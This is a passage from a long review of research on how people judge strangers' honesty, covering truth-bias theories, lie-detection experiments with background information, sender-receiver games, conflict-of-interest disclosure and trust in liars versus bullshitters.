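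The memory bias shrank greatly when the statements appeared one at a time, each with its label printed below. People were then no more likely to misremember the label of a false statement than that of a true one. Pantazi and colleagues suspect that people understand that a statement is false but later remember it without the label, especially if it was part of a coherent story. If so, the problem arises after people have understood the statement, whereas Gilbert proposed that it arises as they understand it. This may be worse in practice, because someone who has correctly dismissed a stranger's story may still draw on it later.

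The experiments with informative and implausible statements make it hard to maintain Gilbert's view that people automatically believe everything they understand. The view still has defenders, particularly among philosophers. *Belief*, for example, cites evidence that people reason from information they took in while distracted, as they would from a belief.

### Two explanations of truth bias

People can have a truth bias even if belief is not automatic in Gilbert's sense. Under Levine's more modest truth-default theory, people passively presume others to be honest because they don't think of the possibility of a lie or can't find enough evidence for one. They abandon this presumption and start to weigh the evidence only if something makes them suspicious enough.

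Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector") that people do not believe or disbelieve statements by default. They first look for information about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail. If that tells them little, they rely on more general information, for example that most people are honest, that salespeople often lie, or that a particular person rarely lies. In this account, truth bias is an informed guess, and people who have reason to expect lies should be biased toward disbelief instead.

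Street cites several findings in support. Police officers say they expect most people to lie to them, and they tend to judge statements to be lies. When researchers make people suspicious, distracting them barely changes how many statements they judge to be lies, which suggests that disbelief doesn't always take extra effort. Truth bias shrinks when people can answer "unsure", so some of it must come from forcing them to choose.

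Street also objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers, so whenever someone judges a statement to be a lie, a supporter can say that something must have triggered that judgment. The criticism is fair, although Street has a rival theory to promote. Street acknowledges that the adaptive account has a similar gap, because it does not specify how people choose between different kinds of general information or combine them.

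### An experiment with cues of known value

To test the adaptive account, researchers need to know how informative each cue is, which is nearly impossible with real liars. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, therefore invented the people to be judged. They told 80 participants about a trivia game whose players had all had a chance to cheat and denied cheating. Participants then learned how four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice or pauses in mid-sentence, related to honesty. For each cue, they judged 40 players who had supposedly shown it, and found out each time whether they were right.

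The researchers set in advance how informative each cue would be. Depending on the cue, between 20% and 80% of the players who showed it were telling the truth. A cue at either extreme is quite informative, while one at 50% gives no information.

Next, the researchers told half of the participants that the game had been easy, so most players had no need to cheat and were telling the truth. They told the rest that it had been hard, so most players were lying. Everyone then judged more players, without feedback. When the cue was uninformative, participants who had been told the game was easy judged 67% of the denials to be true, compared with 41% for those told it was hard. The more informative the cue, the less the game's supposed difficulty affected their judgments.

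Street and colleagues fitted a model in which people combine the cue and the story by Bayes' theorem:

odds of judging "true" = odds from the cue × odds from the story

The model's best estimate was that the story alone would lead people to judge about 60% of denials true if the game was easy and 40% if it was hard, or odds of 1.5 and 0.67. A worthless cue multiplies these odds by 1, which leaves the percentages 20 points apart. An 80% cue multiplies them by 4, which raises the percentages to 86% and 73%, only 13 points apart. A model in which people use only the cue or the story, whichever is more informative, fitted nearly as well, so the experiment doesn't settle how people combine the two.

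The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their guesses to the setting when they have no better information. It is weaker evidence against Levine's truth-default theory, which is mainly about people who aren't thinking about lies. Participants had to judge whether each player was lying or telling the truth, so they had the possibility of lying in mind throughout.

### Does suspicion make people more accurate?

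Expecting lies can raise people's accuracy without making them any better at telling lies from truths. Suppose 80% of the trivia players had lied and the only cue was worthless. Participants who thought the game was hard judged 59% of such denials to be lies, so they would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 40% for those who thought it was easy. If 80% of the players had been honest, those who thought the game was hard would be right only 45% of the time, compared with 60% for the others.

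Street therefore predicts that when people expect lies, their accuracy will rise with the share of lies, the reverse of the straight-line effect that Levine and colleagues found. On either theory, suspicion helps only if it suits the setting, and someone who knows nothing about a source can't tell whether it does.

Street and Masip (2015), in *The source of the truth bias*, found that people become less trusting when they judge the same speaker repeatedly. In their first experiment, 83 students watched each speaker answer three questions about a filmed theft, and judged after every answer whether the speaker was lying. The share of "truth" judgments fell from 61% after the first answer to 56% after the second and 54% after the third. It also fell when the researchers showed the answers in reverse order, so the decline wasn't just due to the speakers becoming less convincing.

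The students caught more lies as they went on, but they also disbelieved more true statements, and their ability to tell the two apart did not measurably improve. The decline in trust did not depend on how much time they had to think. A later experiment suggested that the decline depended more on whether the speaker's answers seemed consistent.

### A source about which nothing is known

All three theories predict that people will believe an ordinary stranger, at least at first. Gilbert's theory predicts this because the hearer has understood the statement, truth-default theory because nothing has aroused suspicion, and the adaptive account because most people the hearer has dealt with were honest. Their predictions differ when the hearer expects lies. In a market notorious for fraud, the adaptive account predicts that a shopper will doubt a seller who has done nothing suspicious. Truth-default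 theory can also explain this doubt by treating the market's reputation as a trigger for suspicion.

A new kind of source is a harder case because people have no experience of how often such sources are honest. Truth-default theory still predicts that people will believe it, unless its strangeness makes them suspicious, because they presume honesty without needing that experience. The adaptive account makes no definite prediction. People might assume that the new source is honest as often as sources in general, or as often as whatever it most resembles, and the accuracy of their guess depends on how well the comparison fits. For example, they would tend to believe a source that reminds them of a helpful colleague but not one that reminds them of a sales call.

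Street and colleagues did not include a group who knew nothing about how many players had cheated. They expect such people would mostly believe the players, much like those who thought the game was easy. But cheating at a trivia game is a familiar kind of dishonesty, and people already have some idea of how common it is.

Street advises people without diagnostic information to admit that they are unsure and not to judge. The students who had to wait to find out whether a statement was true seem to have briefly withheld judgment, but they knew that they would be told the answer.

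## Experiments that give the judge background information

J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw argued that people do poorly in most lie detection experiments partly because researchers give them no useful information about the situation. In the experiments they reported in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), they gave some judges such information. According to Sanchez's summary, judges over eight experiments were right 75% of the time with this information and 57% without it.

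### Comparing a statement with known facts

*Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) describes two kinds of information that Blair and colleagues gave judges. Some judges learned what people normally do, or what is possible, in the speaker's situation. Others learned facts of the case, for example from a preliminary report on a crime that a suspect truthfully or falsely denied.

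If a suspect says, "I've never been in that office," a judge who knows nothing about the case can tell little from the denial, because an innocent person would say the same. If the judge learns that the suspect's fingerprints were on the office desk, the denial conflicts with the evidence. Knowing what is normal helps less directly. A student who claims to have finished a two-hour exam in ten minutes without a mistake has not contradicted any particular fact, but anyone who knows the exam will doubt the claim.

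In all but one of the studies, judges with and without the information saw the same behaviour, so one group can't have had speakers who were easier to read. Reid, a company that teaches an interrogation technique, treats the results in *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) as support for its practice of reading a suspect's "behavior symptoms" together with the facts of the case. Judges who knew the facts did better, but they may have learned nothing from the suspect's behaviour, so the results don't show that reading it helps.

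In the first study by Blair and colleagues, judges who learned what was normal in the situation were no more accurate than judges who did not. Accuracy improved only when the researchers motivated judges to do well and pointed out what information they had and what it meant. People who know something relevant to a stranger's story usually get no such prompting, so 75% may overestimate their accuracy.

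A judge who is 75% accurate could still make many false accusations. If accuracy were the same for lies and truths, and 10% of statements were lies, 25% of "lie" verdicts would be correct. At 57% accuracy, about 13% would be correct.

### Knowing the speaker's incentive

Bond and colleagues instead gave judges information about what the speaker stood to gain by lying. To create the statements, they had 32 students list their favourite and least favourite high school courses and then watch a clock for 15 minutes, which students in a pilot test had found boring. Another student, the instructor, then asked each of them to describe one of the two courses on camera.

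The speakers could say that they liked the course or that they disliked it. One answer would mean another 15 minutes of watching the clock, while the other would help the experiment and let the speaker leave at once with full credit. All 32 speakers gave the answer that let them leave, which was a lie for 16 of them and the truth for the other 16.

The researchers then showed recordings of the instructors and speakers to other students, who judged whether each speaker had lied.

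| Experiment | What the judges got | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The incentive, then the speaker with sound | 99% |
| 2 | The speaker with sound | 58% |
| 2 | The incentive | 97% |
| 3 | The speaker without sound | 51% |
| 3 | The incentive | 97% |
| 3 | The incentive, then the speaker without sound | 76% |

Judges who saw only the instructor explaining the incentive did far better than those who watched and heard the speaker. They correctly assumed that speakers would do what the incentive favored. But in Experiment 3, judges who knew the incentive and saw a silent video of the speaker were right only 76% of the time. They would have been right about 97% of the time if they had ignored the video.

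Their score is close to 74%, the average of the scores for the incentive alone and the silent video alone. One would expect this score from people who judged by the incentive a little more than half the time and by the speaker's appearance the rest of the time.

Bond and colleagues considered whether these judges had thought their fellow students too principled to lie for convenience. If so, most of the judges' mistakes should have been believing liars. But they believed 18% of the liars and disbelieved 29% of the honest speakers. Bond and colleagues suggest that liars may work harder at looking honest, while people who are telling the truth expect others to see that they are.

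The researchers also considered a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant details make people less willing to draw a conclusion from relevant ones. They doubted this explanation because the speaker's behaviour was just as visible in Experiment 1, where it did no harm. They think knowing the incentive made the situation familiar, so judges who could hear the speaker focused on the words and used them to confirm what they already suspected. With the sound off, judges had only the speaker's appearance, and they trusted it because people commonly believe that liars give themselves away.

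The sound also gave judges background information. The instructor's explanation had to reveal whether the speaker was describing a favourite or a least favourite course, since otherwise nobody could have worked out which answer would be a lie. A judge who then heard the speaker criticise a favourite course knew that this was a lie. With the sound off, the judge had to guess whether the speaker had given in to the incentive, and might reasonably have hoped that the speaker's face would help.

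If so, the 99% in Experiment 1 mostly comes from checking statements against a known fact. The 97% scores are better evidence that people can use incentives, because those judges never saw how the speaker responded.

Such high scores are possible only because every speaker followed the incentive. Suppose 60% of the speakers with an incentive to lie had lied, and everyone else had told the truth. A judge who relied only on the incentive would then be right 80% of the time, but 40% of the people this judge accused of lying would be honest.

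Many real incentives are even less informative. Bond and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for murder who denies the crime. He has a strong motive to deny it whether or not he is guilty, so his motive does not help the jury decide whether to believe him.

### Familiar situations

Judges can also bring their own background information. In 1989, James Stiff and colleagues proposed the "situational familiarity" hypothesis, which holds that people who know a situation can picture what the speaker describes and judge whether it is plausible, while people who don't know it rely more on how the speaker looks and sounds.

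*Listening, Not Watching* (Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments in which people who were more familiar with the situation were better at recognizing both lies and truths, so they weren't simply more trusting or more suspicious. They also relied more on what speakers said and less on nonverbal behaviour, and this was associated with their higher accuracy.

Ordinary knowledge can help people judge whether someone is lying. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) describes a 2001 study in which college students judged interviews. Their accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campuses. A student who knows which campus buildings are locked at night and how long it takes to walk between them may notice a mistake that an outsider would miss.

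It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from knowledge and how much from paying attention to the right things. Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013), in *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, manipulated how familiar the situation seemed to participants, and those who found it more familiar were 21% more accurate. If merely feeling familiar with a situation helps that much, people who know nothing about a stranger could do much better just by concentrating on the stranger's words.

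Ignoring a speaker's face probably prevents some mistakes, as it would have in Bond's Experiment 3, but it helps much only if the words contain something the judge can recognize as false or implausible. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who read only a transcript were about as accurate as people who also heard or saw the speaker.

### Comparing a suspect's answers in two interviews

A judge with no outside facts can still compare a person's statements with each other. In several experiments, however, liars were about as consistent as honest people, even though inconsistency seems like an obvious sign of lying. Liars rehearse a story and repeat it, while honest people try to recall the event each time they describe it, and their memories change a little.

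Masip and colleagues designed an interview that makes it hard for liars to repeat a prepared story. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could use the results to detect lies. The interviews came from an earlier experiment with 48 suspects. Half had committed a mock crime, while the other half had instead done four harmless tasks with an experimenter. The guilty suspects had to claim that they had done these tasks too, and could prepare by asking the experimenter about them.

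An interviewer asked each suspect 16 short questions about the tasks. Some were about the main events, such as what the first task was, and others were about details that a liar might not think to ask about, such as the number of chairs in the office. The interviewer held a chronometer and warned suspects that slow answers could be a sign of lying. A week later, suspects unexpectedly had to answer the same questions again.

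The interviewers were right about 54% of the suspects, recognizing 71% of the honest ones and 40% of the liars. None of them had interviewed the same suspect twice. Masip and colleagues then gave 475 students and 142 Spanish police officers transcripts of both interviews, with the answers side by side. Different groups received different instructions.

| How the readers judged the suspects | Students | Police officers |
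|---|---|---|
| By counting consistent answers | 65% | 60% |
| By counting consistent answers to questions about the main events | 74% | 72% |
| However they liked | 76% | 77% |
| By counting evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| By counting consistent answers that were not evasive | 88% | 93% |
| By checking answers against the correct ones | 99% | 99% |

Readers who could judge however they liked were much more accurate than the researchers had expected. About 90% of these students said they had checked whether suspects gave the same answers both times, and about a third had noticed when suspects didn't know the answers. Readers who only counted consistent answers did worse than those without instructions. They were particularly bad at recognizing honest suspects, perhaps because innocent people also forget details such as the number of chairs.

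Evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", were a better sign of lying. But they suggest lying only if an innocent person would know the answer, so whoever writes the questions has to know what an innocent person would know. The researchers knew what the innocent suspects had seen because they had set up the tasks themselves. Readers of the transcripts could benefit from these well-chosen questions without knowing the correct answers.

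The accuracy of the readers without instructions is still the strongest evidence here that people can detect strangers' lies without knowing the facts of the case. However, the innocent suspects had all done the same tasks, so their answers resembled each other, and readers may have identified the liars by comparing suspects. Twelve of the 81 students in this group said they had made such comparisons, but the accuracy of the other 69 was still about 75%.

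The method may not work as well elsewhere. Masip and colleagues note that real suspects may expect a second interview, and that honest people with poor memories could look guilty. They also took the cutoffs for the counting methods from the same interviews, so those scores may not carry over to other cases. They think it is too early to use the method in practice.

Someone who receives a text from an unknown number might adapt the idea by asking the sender a few specific questions, then repeating them some days later. But a sender who forwarded the message in good faith would also be unable to answer, and could honestly reply, "I don't know, a friend sent it to me."

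### Questions based on evidence

Besides comparing known facts with what a suspect has already said, police can use those facts to choose their questions. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues studied this approach in *Strategic use of evidence during police interviews* (2006).

Suppose investigators have footage of a suspect entering a shop on the afternoon of a theft. If they show it to him first, a guilty suspect can say he went in to buy milk. If they withhold it while they ask him to describe his afternoon and then whether he was near the shop, he has to decide what to admit without knowing what they know. An innocent customer has little reason to hide the visit, but a thief may well deny it and so contradict the footage.

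The interviewer here gives the liar an opportunity to make a mistake instead of waiting for one. This requires the footage and enough knowledge of the case to see which questions will lead up to it. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine therefore recommends investigating before interviewing, so that the interviewer can ask good questions and understand the answers. He also recommends treating any judgment as provisional, since a story that seems plausible may seem less so once more facts are known.

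The same method can make an honest person look like a liar if the evidence is wrong. If the man in the footage only resembles an innocent suspect, the suspect will truthfully deny having been in the shop, and his denial will seem to confirm his guilt.

### Weak or misleading information

In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the information was true and useful. Bond and colleagues could have switched the labels in Experiment 2, so that judges saw an incentive to lie for every honest speaker and an incentive to tell the truth for every liar. Judges who reasoned exactly as before would then have been right about 3% of the time, and they would have had no way of noticing that the labels were wrong.

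Incriminating information can also change how people interpret ambiguous evidence. People who have been told something incriminating about a speaker may hear incriminating words in a poor recording of a harmless conversation. The recording then seems to support the suspicion but is not independent evidence for it.

Even accurate background information can make judges too suspicious. Without it, adults judge children's truthfulness about as accurately as they judge other adults'. Quas's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* reports a meta-analysis of 45 experiments in which adults correctly classified 54% of children's statements (63.8% of truths and 47.5% of lies).

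O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, showed 400 adults videos of interviews with children who were either telling the truth or lying to conceal a transgression they had been involved in. Some of the adults learned beforehand about the possible transgression and how the children might have been coached. This information substantially improved their overall accuracy and their ability to recognize lies. It helped most when the interviewer had asked children to recall what happened in their own words, rather than asking yes-or-no questions.

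These adults also became biased toward thinking that children were lying. In another study, O'Connor and colleagues gave 100 adults a simpler account of the coaching. Their accuracy was slightly lower but still well above chance, and the bias disappeared. The details of the coaching had apparently made the first group more suspicious as well as better informed. An investigator who mostly meets honest children might therefore prefer the simpler account, even though it leads to slightly lower accuracy when half of the children are lying.

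In *The Effects of Knowledge of Case Evidence on Deception Detection Accuracy*, Hunter (2020) varied whether judges had information about a case and whether they expected the suspect to lie or tell the truth. Preliminary results suggested that the information did not make judges more accurate but did make them more likely to believe the suspect, whatever they had been led to expect. These results come from a student's research presentation, so they deserve little weight compared with the larger experiments. They are consistent with Blair's first study, in which relevant information alone did not improve accuracy.

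People may also make little use of information about how common lies are. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaacov Schul and others (2007) in which judges learned that at most a third of the events they would see were deceptive, and received evidence that this was correct. The judges could have been right at least 67% of the time by calling every event truthful, but they called many events deceptive and scored below 60%. Participants in Street's trivia game experiment, however, did adjust their guesses to the setting.

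Schul and colleagues think judges ignore base rates because they hope to do better by working out what is going on in each case. Ignoring base rates lowered the judges' score, though calling every event truthful would have caught no deceptions.

### Judges who have no background information

The improvement with background information suggests that people can reason about lies but mostly lacked information to reason from. The students who did barely better than chance when judging Bond's speakers from silent video were nearly perfect when they judged incentives. Similar readers judged 76% of Masip's suspects correctly without a list of correct answers and 99% with one. This fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that accuracy is low because cues are weak. The improvement gives no reason to expect that a person who has only a stranger's message could reach 75% by trying harder.

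Meeting the stranger does not make up for missing facts either. Masip's interviewers sat in front of the suspects and were right 54% of the time, while people who had never seen the suspects but knew the correct answers were almost always right. The comparison is not quite fair, because the interviewers were also busy asking questions. Still, someone who doubts a story would probably do better to spend an hour checking it than talking to the person who told it.

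The judges in these experiments also had good reason to trust what the researchers told them. A person who receives a message from an unknown number has to find background information and decide whether it is reliable, and some of what looks like background information may come from the message itself. The quarantine texts mentioned the Stafford Act and a meeting with the president. Readers who could not check these details may have taken them as facts that supported the story, but the details were part of the same unverified testimony.

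Checking statements can also reveal less about deception outside the laboratory than inside it. Bond's speakers knew which courses they liked, and Masip's innocent suspects knew they had been in the office. When speakers must know the truth, a false statement is good evidence of a lie. It is much weaker evidence against someone who forwards a false warning about a quarantine, because that person may believe it.

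## Experiments with advisers whose motives are known, uncertain or hidden

When Bond and colleagues told judges what the speakers stood to gain, the judges did very well, because every speaker followed the incentive. Real advisers are less predictable, and people often don't know what an adviser wants. Economists study such situations with sender-receiver games. The sender knows a fact and sends a message about it. The receiver sees the message and chooses an action that determines what both players earn. The experimenter decides how far the players' interests agree, by setting the payoffs, and how much the receiver knows about this. The message is often just a number or a fixed sentence, so the receiver has no face, voice or story to examine.

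*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed mathematically that the further the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, the less a costless message can convey. The theorem is correct, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) had to repair part of the proof. In a standard example from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), the sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, but the sender wants the guess to be 1/8 too high.

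If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would add 1/8 to each, so the receiver has no reason to believe them. The sender can still credibly report whether the number is below or above 1/4. The receiver then guesses the middle of that range, which is 1/8 or 5/8. A sender whose number is exactly 1/4 would like a guess of 3/8, which is equally far from both. Senders with lower numbers therefore prefer to report "low", and senders with higher numbers prefer to report "high". A more precise report would not be credible, and if the sender wanted the guess to be 1/4 too high, no report would be.

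### An adviser who may be biased

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows what the sender wants. Cain notes in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that they did not examine receivers who lack this information.

A simple example shows what difference it makes. A product is good with probability 0.5. An honest adviser reports the truth, while a biased one always says "good". If q is the probability that the adviser is biased, then after hearing "good":

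chance that the product is good = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q)

The 0.5 in the numerator is the chance that the product is good, in which case either adviser says so. The 0.5q is the chance that the product is bad and a biased adviser praises it.

| Probability that the adviser is biased (q) | Chance that a product called "good" is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 1 | 50% |

Suppose one shop employs only honest advisers, while 80% of the advisers in another are biased. A customer who can't tell which shop this is has to use the average, 40%, and will think a recommended product has a 71% chance of being good. The actual chance is 100% in the honest shop and 56% in the other. The customer has reasoned correctly, and can improve the estimate only by finding out more about the shop.

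Someone who knows which way an adviser might be biased can learn more from some messages than from others. For example, if the only possible bias is toward selling a product, only an honest adviser would call it bad, so the customer can rely on that message completely. A customer who didn't know the direction of the possible bias could not draw this conclusion.

Several messages from the same adviser can also reveal a bias. An honest adviser praises only half of all products. If the chance that the adviser is biased starts at 40%, it rises to 57% after one "good", 73% after two and 84% after three. The customer can work this out without trying any of the products, but must know that only half of them are good. Cain reports that stock analysts in the early 1990s recommended buying about six times as often as selling, and that by the end of the decade the ratio had reached 50 to 1. Less than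 a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its stock "Buy" or "Strong Buy". An investor who saw only one of these ratings could not have noticed the pattern.

### Receivers who cannot see the payoffs

In *Deception: The Role of Consequences*, Uri Gneezy used a game in which receivers did not know what either player stood to gain. The sender knew how much money two options, A and B, would pay each player. The sender told the receiver that one of them would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose an option. A always paid the receiver more and B paid the sender more, so recommending B was a lie. *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) summarizes the results.

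| Option A: sender / receiver | Option B: sender / receiver | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% |
| $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% |
| $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% |

Receivers followed the message about 80% of the time. Someone who always followed it would have got the better option 83% of the time with the payoffs in the middle row, but only 48% of the time with the payoffs in the bottom row. Receivers could not have adjusted to this, because they read the same sentences whatever the payoffs were. Following the message was still reasonable, since about two thirds of the messages were true on average, but it did not separate the true messages from the lies.

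Knowing only what the sender had to gain would not have been enough either. In the top and middle rows a lie earned the sender an extra dollar, but senders lied about half as often when it would cost the receiver $10 instead of $1. Many senders also disliked lying itself. When Gneezy let other players choose between the options directly, with an 80% chance that the choice would take effect, 66%, 42% and 91% chose B, far more than had lied to get it. To predict whether a sender will lie, a receiver would therefore need to know both players' stakes and something about the sender's benevolence and conscience.

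Hidden motives can also make communication worse over time. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders, each with private preferences, sent messages to the same receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, they did so more as the experiment went on, and communication broke down.

### Receivers who know the motive

If people trust biased advisers only because they don't know about the bias, telling them about it should end that trust. Cai and Wang tested this with 92 participants, mostly undergraduates, in their main sessions. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more points the closer it was to the secret number. The sender earned the most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a set amount,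 which both players knew.

| Gap | What the sender can credibly report, in theory | Correlation of messages with receivers' choices: theory / actual | Receivers' average points: theory / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 / 0.97 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is at most 3 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00 / 0.54 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

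Receivers relied less on the messages as the gap grew, so they understood that the sender's motive mattered. But when the gap was 4, they still relied on messages that should have contained no useful information. They would have earned about six points more per round by ignoring every message and always choosing 5.

The messages still contained information because some senders told the truth. When the gap was 4 and the message was "5", the secret number was 5 in 29% of cases and 1 in 44%, and it averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed the message and chose 5 would have averaged about 70 points. A receiver who assumed that every sender lied by the full gap and chose 1 would have averaged about 69, and one who chose 3 would have averaged about 80. The best response was to discount the message about half as much as the motive alone suggested, but a receiver could work that out only by knowing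 how many senders were honest.

After each round, the players learned the secret number and what both had earned, but one group showed no clear improvement over 31 rounds. They met a new partner every time, so they could learn about senders in general but not about any particular one. Researchers have since put AI models in the sender's place. In *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), a model reports the position of a red circle to a client who can't see it.

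Receivers in this game could discount a "5", but they had to discount it equally whether the sender was truthful or lying. Discounting like this can save people money even when they don't detect any particular deception. Much of what people call healthy scepticism toward salespeople is probably this kind of discounting.

### Silence and half-truths

Advisers can also mislead people by leaving things out. Suppose restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each can display its true grade or nothing. Restaurants with a 5 will display it. If all the others displayed nothing, customers would expect their grades to average 2.5, so restaurants with a 3 or 4 would do better to display theirs. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would display theirs as well. Customers who think this through will assume that a restaurant displaying no grade has a 1.

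Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders in their game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. The sender's motive was plain, so receivers had all the information they needed to infer that silence meant bad news, but many did not complete the reasoning.

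*Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders with a conflict of interest preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth. Receivers were highly sensitive to the wording. A stranger's silence is harder to interpret, because the receiver often can't tell whether the stranger had more to say.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Doctors, financial advisers and researchers often have to disclose what they stand to gain from their advice. This gives people some of the background information they lack about strangers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can also change the advice.

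The researchers had 147 students play the role of adviser or estimator. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the more accurately they guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one of the groups where advisers earned more for high guesses, estimators could read about this conflict of interest in a note in large bold type under the advice. Advisers also privately recorded their own best estimate, which earned them money if it was accurate, so the researchers could measure how far the advice differed from what the adviser believed.

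| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars of coins were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who wanted an accurate guess suggested about $1.70 too little, and those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $2 too much. Counting the coins later would have revealed errors of similar size in both groups' advice, although only the second group had a reason to mislead.

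Disclosure raised the advice by another $4, so estimators who knew about the conflict had to discount it by that much more to offset the increase, but they did not discount enough. Cain and colleagues examined two reasons for the inflated advice in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have disclosed the conflict.

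Even people who are clearly warned about an adviser's motive may not know how much to discount the advice. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some students learned that the person suggesting the answer wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that the suggestion was random or that the person might have had some motive. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

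These experiments do not establish that disclosure always fails. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, so a patient looking for deliberate lies will find none and may wrongly conclude that the advice is sound. The coin-jar advisers were also anonymous, whereas Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied a similar game in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

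### How much people discount a stranger's advice

Research on ordinary advice suggests that people tend to trust advisers too little, although the coin-jar experiment might suggest the opposite. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found in three studies that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a city has 200,000 inhabitants and hears an adviser suggest 300,000 would settle on about 230,000. If the adviser is equally well informed and honest, the midpoint of 250,000 would be a better guess on average.

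Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A stranger has no reputation yet, so people give the stranger's advice whatever weight they give advisers in general.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends this caution. It argues that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but that they bring with them a habit that serves them well elsewhere, where trusting too much can do them serious harm. This would help explain why they discount honest advice too much and biased advice too little, as they may be applying much the same discount to everyone. Other explanations are possible, such as that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for the adviser's.

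People who know an adviser's incentives seem to reason well about them. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), Oktar and colleagues (2025) found that an optimal Bayesian model best captured how people decide how much to learn from an adviser. In such a model, the listener considers what an adviser with that knowledge and those motives would say if the claim were true, and what they would say if it were false. The calculation about the biased adviser is a simple version of this. The finding does not contradict the evidence that coin-jar estimators discounted too little, because a model can describe people better than its rivals do and still be imperfect.

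*Under the Influence* also cites Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that listeners are not vigilant about speakers who exploit the way listeners interpret them. The coin-jar advisers did something similar when they raised their suggestions because they expected them to be discounted. So people may reason well about what an adviser wants and still fail to account for how the adviser adapts to that reasoning.

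### Liars and people who do not care about the truth

Psychologists follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling someone indifferent to the truth a "bullshitter". *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in which John Petrocelli and colleagues compared trust in bullshitters with trust in liars.

In the first, 204 students rated how likely 42 statements were to be true. Half of the statements were true. The students learned that the statements came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. They trusted the average person most and the liar least.

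They may have been right to trust the bullshitter more than the liar. If a liar always says the opposite of the truth, anyone who knows this should believe the opposite of each statement. A bullshitter's statement gives no evidence either way, so the listener should find the claim as likely as before. For most claims, that means believing the bullshitter more than the liar.

The other two experiments provide better evidence of a mistake. They used the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. In the second experiment, 293 students read 66 statements, some of them twice, and later rated the truth of these and some new ones. Some students learned that the author had included obvious lies, others that the author had written without regard for the truth ("bullshit"). Getting this warning before reading the statements reduced the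 effect of repetition in every group. When the warning came afterwards, students warned about lies corrected their judgments, but those warned about bullshit still found the repeated false statements more believable.

The word "obvious" may have helped the first group by encouraging them to look for plainly absurd claims. In the third experiment, 318 students learned that exactly half of the statements were false, lies or bullshit, depending on their group, and the pattern was the same. Giving the proportion was meant to keep the groups from making different assumptions about how many statements were false. It may not have done so completely, since bullshit is sometimes true, but such assumptions would not explain why repetition made a statement more convincing.

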